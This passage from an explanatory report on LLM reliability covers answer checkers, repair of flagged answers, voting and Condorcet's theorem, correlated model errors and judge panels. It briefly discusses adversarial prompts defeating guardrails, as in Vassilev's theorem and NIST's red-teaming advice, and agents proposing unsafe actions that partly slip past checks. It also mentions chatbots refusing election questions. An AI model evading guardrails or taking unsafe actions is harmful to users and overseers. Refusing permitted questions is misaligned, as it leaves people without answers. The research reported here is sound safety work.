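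A single added passage caused much of the instability, and adding more made only a modest difference. Letting the checkers reason for longer, or adjusting their prompt to account for the added context, helped only a little.

These percentages show that error rates from a test without documents may not hold once documents are added. For checks on the customer's message, a developer can avoid the problem by running the check before the search, as NeMo Guardrails does. The percentages don't carry over to grounding checks, which have to read the documents.

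### Rewriting answers that fail

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared retrying a flagged answer with repairing it, using a product that their own company makes. RAIL Guard scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight criteria, including safety, reliability and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four leading models, 426 scored below the pass mark of 7. The researchers put each of these through three treatments, with up to three attempts each:

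| Treatment | Passed on all eight criteria | Passed on five criteria | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Original model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Second, safety-trained model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second model rescued nearly every answer, but usefulness, as rated by GPT-5.2, fell 22.3% from the original 4.70. At the shop, for example, the reply "Please see our refund policy" contains no false promise and would pass a grounding check, but it doesn't tell the customer whether the kettle qualifies.

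Much of the gap between 96.9% and 49.1% comes from three criteria (transparency, accountability and inclusivity) that between 82% and 93% of all the original answers failed. Retrying rarely fixes a fault that almost every answer has. Without those criteria, the gap narrows to 17 points. The experiment used RAIL Guard's scores both to guide the rewriting and to test whether it had worked, and factual accuracy was only part of one criterion. The results therefore show that specific feedback helps a model score better on the checker that produced the feedback, but not that the answers became more accurate.

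Revision can also make answers worse, as it did for 21 of the 169 answers that still failed after the original model revised them. False alarms add to this risk because they send good text to be rewritten. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the checker caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it sent for repair were unsupported. Another 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination never reached the repair stage.

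Checking only the answers most likely to be wrong can limit false alarms. RAIL Guard gives a confidence level with each score, and it failed 26.2% of the answers in the quarter with the lowest confidence and 0.56% in the quarter with the highest. The checker from the worked example would be right in 74% of its flags in the first group and only 4% in the second. But RAIL Guard produced both the confidence levels and the verdicts, so a shop would have to confirm the pattern with answers that people had checked.

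Verma and colleagues also tested RAIL Guard on models that can take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file. It checked each proposed action and, if it blocked one, prompted the model for a new plan. Unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 7.1% of runs, so about two-thirds of them still went ahead. False alarms stayed at about 2%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

### Chatbots on how to vote

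A chatbot can avoid wrong answers about voting by refusing to discuss elections, but this leaves voters' questions unanswered. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the US midterm elections, and that a study had found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated.

### Vassilev's theorem

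Some users deliberately try to defeat guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, an expert on such attacks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a theorem that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning one written to make a system break its rules (*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, *IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026).

The proof, which Vassilev (2025) also gives in a preprint of the same title, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He first assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden request without changing its meaning.

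For any large number *n*, the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter and each prints at most one prompt. If the guardrails could verify a proof of the statement for even one forbidden prompt, someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof of the statement that the guardrails accept, and prints the prompt it is about. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (30 bits if *n* is a billion). For a large enough *n*, the program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. Because this is a contradiction, the guardrails can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though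 it is true of infinitely many.

Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case and points out that no organization has the resources to test every possible prompt.

The statements that the guardrails can't prove are about how complex a prompt is. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails, but the proof in the preprint doesn't establish this, because guardrails can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. For example, a finite set of guardrails could stop every forbidden prompt by blocking all prompts, though its false alarm rate would be 100%. The conclusion is still plausible for a chatbot that has to remain useful, and the better evidence for it is that people keep finding new ways past existing guardrails.

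Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns whether a successful attack exists, not how often ordinary answers go wrong. A miss rate is an average over the questions customers ask, and it could be 20% or 0.002% without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also applies to open-ended language, whereas the shop's refund rule only compares a number of days with 30.

NIST concludes that developers need to keep improving guardrails after installing them. It recommends that they employ teams to look for weaknesses before attackers do, update the guardrails to address what those teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have.

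Checkers for ordinary errors also need regular attention, even if nobody attacks them. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers published after its training data ended, the share of real citations it flagged rose from 41% to 76%. Error rates can also change when the material stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real citations in the main test in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, when the researchers reran the test through the same outside service.

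## How several answers are combined by a vote

A grounding check can't work without a source text, but a vote needs only several answers to the same question.

### Repeated runs and different models

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known vote among runs of a single model. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The software samples 40 responses, ignores the reasoning and counts the final answers. The idea is that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM got 56.5% right when it always took the most likely token and 74.4% right with the vote. A much weaker model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

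Voting adds less accuracy now that models are more accurate to begin with. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight open models eight times on each problem. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, models that reason before answering started at 95–96% accuracy and gained 1.1 percentage points from voting. The other models started at 84–90% and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. On the four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

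A vote among different models works the same way, except that each model usually votes once. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered each multiple-choice question about radiology. The researchers treated the most common answer as the group's decision and measured the strength of the consensus by the share of models that chose it. A shop might prefer this kind of vote because a second model may not misread the refund policy in the same way as the first, although different models also share many errors.

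### Turning free text into votes

Software can count multiple-choice answers directly, but two correct replies to a customer will rarely have the same wording. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting the model to end with "The answer is" and counting only what followed. The shop could similarly ask the model for a reply to the customer plus a field containing "refund", "no refund" or "unclear". It would then count the field values and send one of the replies from the winning group. The vote covers only the field, so the chosen reply might still include an invented delivery time or phone number.

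When answers are free text, they must be grouped by meaning before the votes can be counted. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether two answers agree or contradict each other. A language model can make that judgement, but this adds another source of error. If it treats "no refund" and "no refund, but we can offer store credit" as the same answer, store credit may be counted as part of the majority answer even though only one run offered it.

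Requiring an exact match can also waste much of what the voters found. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes panels of models that look for faulty steps in written reasoning. When enough models flagged the same step to form a majority, the finding was correct 86–93% of the time. But the models often flagged different steps, so the vote found only 38–63% of the faults. Collecting every fault any model reported worked better, as did having the models consolidate their findings.

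### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. There are two possible answers, one of them right. Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and *p* is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

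For *n* voters, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

In the refund example, where each run is right 70% of the time, all three runs are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. A majority vote of three is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five voters, this rises to 83.7%.

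| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

The bottom row shows the theorem in reverse. If the model misreads the policy in seven runs out of ten, 11 votes produce the right answer less than 8% of the time. In both directions, the split settles near the underlying probabilities as votes accumulate, so the more likely answer wins.

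The theorem fits repeated runs of one model on one question well, because the runs are independent draws. But *p* is then the model's accuracy on that question, not its average over all questions. Suppose half of a shop's questions are easy, with each run right 90% of the time, and half are confusing, with each run right 45% of the time. Average accuracy rises from 67.5% with one run to 69.9% with five, because the vote corrects occasional errors on the easy questions. It falls to 68.3% with 11 runs and approaches 50% as more are added, because the vote eventually gets almost every confusing question wrong. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a mix of easy and hard questions can cause this reversal.

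*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers the chance of a correct answer, using 198 graduate-level science questions. Going from one run to 64 did so on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore miss the questions that voting made worse. Strong agreement wasn't a reliable sign of correctness. On the questions where the runs agreed most, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. These were weak models on very hard questions, so the proportions would be different at a support desk.

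### Winning with less than half the votes

With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than each rival. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this case. If each independent voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. They computed these examples:

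| Chance of picking each answer (right one first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

The voters in the last row are wrong almost two times out of three, yet a vote among 101 of them nearly always produces the right answer. They do better than those in the top row because their wrong votes are more scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same explanation for why the right answer can still win the vote when a model solves a problem in only 30% of runs.

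A mathematics problem has many possible wrong results, so mistakes tend to split the vote, which helps explain the early success of self-consistency. A question about whether a customer can have a refund has essentially one wrong answer, so all the mistakes support it. Even in mathematics, mistakes don't always differ. Althoubi tested two Qwen models with reasoning mode on and off and found that wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often with it on. When mistakes do differ, voting still can't supply a fact the model lacks. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would split the vote three ways, and a system should treat such a tie as a reason to abstain.

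### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts a weak model as much as a strong one. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, a majority vote of all five is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone.

With two equally likely answers and independent voters, the best weight for each voter is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The 90% model gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the others gets 0.85. Three weaker models can outvote the best one if the fourth abstains, but not if the fourth agrees with the best one. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time. A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. To set these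 weights, the shop has to measure each model's accuracy on questions with known answers that resemble its customers' questions.

Repeated runs of one model have no separate track records, so researchers have tried weighting each run by the model's own confidence, with little benefit. Wang and colleagues weighted each response by its length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The adjusted probabilities were so similar that the weights made little difference. Without the length adjustment, accuracy was only 59.9%.

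Althoubi tried seven newer ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None beat the unweighted vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, a higher probability for the answer, used as a confidence signal, went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on.

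### Votes to reject an answer

Voters can also judge a finished draft instead of writing their own answers. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose having *n* checkers each approve or disapprove of a draft. If at least *r* of them disapprove, the system discards it and generates another. For a draft that each checker independently rejects with probability *d*, the chance of acceptance is

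$$P(\text{accepted}) = \sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{i}\, d^i(1-d)^{n-i}$$

With 5% of drafts wrong, three independent copies of the shop's earlier checker, which misses 20% of wrong answers and flags 10% of good ones, would give these choices:

| Disapprovals needed to reject | Wrong answers missed | Good answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |
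| 1 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.06% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Rejecting a draft only when at least two checkers disapprove reduces both kinds of error. Letting a single checker reject it makes wrong answers very rare but discards more than a quarter of the good ones. That may be acceptable when a wrong answer is expensive. Watts and Sokol mention that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a discount its chatbot had promised by mistake.

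One test of the method used a customer-service chatbot that sometimes revealed confidential information, with versions of GPT-3.5 as both chatbot and checkers. Six checkers judged each draft, and if at least four disapproved, the chatbot wrote another. It produced 1,137 drafts before the checkers had accepted 1,000. About 15% of the drafts were bad, compared with 3.2% of the accepted answers, and the checkers rejected only one good draft. Since each check cost more than writing a draft, an accepted answer cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one.

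The checkers let through 19% of the bad drafts, whereas the formula predicts 8% from the average approval rates that Watts and Sokol had measured beforehand. They had expected such a gap because some bad drafts are more convincing than others, and a draft that gets past one checker is likely to get past the rest.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, and six disks take 63 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9%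 of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing a million.

The researchers used a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned the move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

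For each move, the software kept sampling responses until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. In the trials, responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. One overlong response contained an early mistake about the position, followed by circular reasoning until it reached the limit. Discarding such responses barely changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Constrained decoding would have forced every response into the required format, hiding the format errors that can signal an unreliable answer.

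To see how reliable the rule is, suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that each vote goes to the right one with probability *p*. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones. Its probability is

$$p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^{j}$$

Swapping every vote turns this into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

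$$p^{\,j}(1-p)^{j+k}$$

The first probability is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second, whatever *j* is. The two kinds of sequence pair off exactly, and one answer eventually gets ahead by *k*, so

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

For the refund question, with *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 3, the vote is right with probability 0.343/0.370, or 92.7%, and takes 6.4 runs on average. A fixed vote of seven runs would be right only 87.4% of the time, because it uses as many runs on clear cases as on close ones.

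For a task with *s* steps, the chance that every step is right is the formula raised to the power *s*. For the 20-disk puzzle it gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | 0.1% of votes wrong | 1% of votes wrong | 10% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% | 0% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97.6% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, increasing the required lead from two votes to three raises the chance of a perfect solution from about one in three to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would give the same chance for a task of a billion steps.

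Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, because they expected it to cost the least of the commercial models they tested. With *k* = 3, it solved the whole puzzle without an error. Most moves needed only a few votes, but step 10,241 took 18. In the sample responses, the wrong answers came from reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. Two of them chose the same illegal move but recorded different resulting positions, so they counted as votes for different candidates.

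### Why it worked on this puzzle

The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. This was true for the Towers of Hanoi. The errors also seemed largely random, since the model got no step wrong both times when the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 sampled steps.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of vote on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right nearly every time but a few wrong in more than half of its attempts. On those few moves, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the share of perfect solutions from 14% to 76%. With 12, the share with voting was only 16%, although that puzzle takes just 168 moves. Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model work out several moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed.

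The Towers of Hanoi also made it easy to pass work from one step to the next, because a short list of disks gave each call the complete position. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that over a million steps, both the chance of a wrong vote and the loss at each handover must be around one in a million or smaller. A summary of a long customer conversation could easily omit something important, and voting at the next step would not recover it.

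Every move also had one right answer in a fixed format, so the software could count votes by exact comparison, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They were testing whether a model can carry out a very long plan, not find one. In a preliminary experiment, they let the system divide a task by itself, and it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers.

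A shop can use part of the method by splitting a refund request into three steps: finding the order, reading the purchase date and applying the 30-day limit. It can then take a vote on each step that uses a model. But if most runs mistake the delivery date for the purchase date, the vote will select the wrong date, so the shop should still take the date from its own records.

### Model Council

Some products now send the same question to several models. Microsoft's Copilot assistant includes Researcher, which compiles reports from the web and a user's work files. In Researcher's Model Council feature, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report. The user receives both reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced the feature in March 2026 together with Critique,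 a mode that separates writing a report from evaluating it.

Microsoft uses a third model to compare the two models' reports. Inc.'s *Microsoft Copilot is using a surprising AI trick* quotes the company as saying that "a dedicated judge model evaluates the reports". Microsoft's description mentions no vote count, and with only two models any disagreement would be a tie. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has a product of the same name. Castellano explains in *What is Model Council?* that Perplexity's product queries three models, and another model then combines their responses into one answer that shows where they agreed and differed.

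Condorcet's arithmetic therefore doesn't apply to either product. If two models answer that a customer can't have a refund and one answers that they can, the summary may adopt the minority answer, rightly or wrongly. A summary suits long reports, which contain too many separate claims for a simple count, and it can point users to disagreements worth checking. Microsoft's version makes checking easier because it keeps the original reports.

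## Why models fail together, and what that does to a vote

The near-certainty in Condorcet's theorem depends on the voters making their errors independently. If five models have all learned the same wrong idea about refunds, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before chatbots existed.

### An experiment with 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A voting system then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Supporters of the method expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

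Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

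The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make the same mistakes on those parts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

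Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Majority voting still greatly reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

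### The effective number of voters

The error correlation ρ measures how strongly two voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each voter is wrong with probability *q*, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

Two models that each get 30% of the shop's questions wrong will both be wrong on 9% of them if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, and on 23.7% if it is 0.7.

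To see what this does to a larger group, count each voter's error as 1 and each right answer as 0, and average over the *N* voters. If *v* is the variance of a single voter's score, the average has a variance of *v*/*N* when the voters are independent. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is

$$\frac{v\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}{N}$$

The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose average would have this same variance:

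$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten voters with ρ = 0.7 have an effective number of 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding 30 more barely changes it, and no number of voters can raise it above 1/ρ, which is 1.43. With ρ = 0.4, ten voters have an effective number of 2.2, and the limit is 2.5.

The accuracy of the vote also depends on how the errors overlap. In one simple case, all the voters give the same answer on a share ρ of the questions and answer independently on the rest. If each voter is right 70% of the time and there are two possible answers, a majority vote is right this often:

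| Error correlation | 3 voters | 11 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 72.5% | 76.7% | 79% |

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used a more gradual form of dependence, in which each voter's judgement combines a shared component with one of its own. They applied the correlations they had measured between open models from different families and assumed that each model is right 80% of the time. Under these conditions, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one model.

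### When every voter is wrong

A vote can only choose among the answers it receives. The co-failure rate β is the share of questions on which every voter is wrong, so no vote can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. The same limit applies to weighted votes and to a program that picks the best model for each question. A system would have to write a new answer to get past this limit, or it could abstain.

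The error correlation doesn't determine β. Suppose that three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each model gets 20 wrong, and each pair shares 10 errors, which makes ρ 0.375 and the effective number of voters 1.7. Those facts fit both of these cases:

| | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors fall on the same 10 questions | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
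| Each pair shares a different 10 questions | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

In the top row, β is 10% and the vote reaches its limit of 90%. In the bottom row, β is zero, so at least one model is right on every question, yet the vote does worse than any single model. A low β therefore leaves room for improvement, but a vote may not achieve it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine β for any group of three or more. A developer has to measure it directly by counting the questions that every model gets wrong. Chen did this for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026:

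| Test | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice (52 models) | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The best single model got 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems right, and the limit for any vote was 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of about 2%, less than half the measured value. But the measured value rests on 17 problems, and some of those may reflect grading errors. The reasoning models in Althoubi's experiments scored 95–96% on MATH-500, and Chen acknowledges that automatic grading can miss correct answers. If the grading software can't recognize the right answer to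 a problem, it will mark every model wrong.

The science results show how much the question format matters. β was about zero when Chen offered the 79 free-response questions with answer options. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right letter by luck. A yes-or-no refund question would also have a low β with that many models, even if none of them understood the policy.

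Chen also tried to get closer to the limit with programs that choose a model for each question. With a pool of 15 models, none did reliably better than always using the best model. One program, itself a language model, chose the same model every time. Simple votes did worse. Across all 455 groups of three models, the majority vote scored on average 2 percentage points below the group's best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points below on a harder set.

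### How often models choose the same wrong answer

On questions with several options, wrong votes do the most damage when they agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second set of answers, from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, and the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

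*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of such agreement. It tested 15 models, without web access, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

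Part of this gap comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones (the worst model scored only 57.7%), but correlated errors matter more. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and a majority of independent voters with that average would be right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so β was 1.6%, or five questions. Manrique and colleagues examined why all the models had failed on these. For two, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose something more concrete. One referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. A better model might answer the first two correctly, but adding more models to the vote won't help when the document is missing.

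Voting can also bring a modest gain. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models from different developers decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, against 82.4% for the best model alone. All three models read the same search results, which probably raised the correlations. Similarly, if a shop gave several models the same outdated refund policy, it would mislead all of them.

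Kota found the models' agreement more useful for deciding when to answer. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes sending the other questions to people.

### Panels of judges

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and some use a panel of models to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people.

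The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their verdicts in a more sophisticated way closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

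A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns the labelling of product data for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations had an effective number of only 2.6 but did better than every individual judge. The panel's average correlation, 0.36, was close to that of Kohli's panel, so a developer can't tell from ρ alone whether a panel will beat its best member.

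Shared errors also distort the grades when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this made weaker models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right if the judge had chosen it too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Similarly, a checker that misreads the refund policy the same way the shop chatbot does would approve the chatbot's false promise.

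### Shared data, shared makers and rising accuracy

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all learn the same common misconceptions. This is a natural explanation for shared errors, but it is hard to test because companies rarely disclose their training data.

It is easier to find out who made a model. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. Some links between models aren't public. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

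More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. As models improve, they make fewer of the simple mistakes that differ from one model to another. The remaining errors may come more often from plausible wrong options or from mistakes in the answer key. If so, a vote is least likely to correct the errors of the best models.

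### How preference optimization makes runs more alike

Repeated runs of one model are independent draws on any single question, but their errors still correlate across questions. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gets question *i* right, and let *p̄* be its average over all questions. The error correlation between two runs is then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

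Two models that are each right 70% of the time can benefit very differently from voting. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so ρ is 0, and with two possible answers a large vote would get nearly everything right. The second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so ρ is 1 and voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. The million-step puzzle suited voting because the errors made on it resembled those of the first model.

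Preference optimization moves a model towards the second pattern because it concentrates probability on preferred answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this effect on Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published copies from before and after this step. In each of the three trials, the models answered 50 questions about common misconceptions by choosing between a true and a false answer. The effective numbers in the last column are for ten runs.

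| Model | Error correlation | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 0.56 | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 0.80 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 0.47 | 67.9% | 1.9 |
| 70 billion parameters, after | 0.75 | 78.1% | 1.3 |

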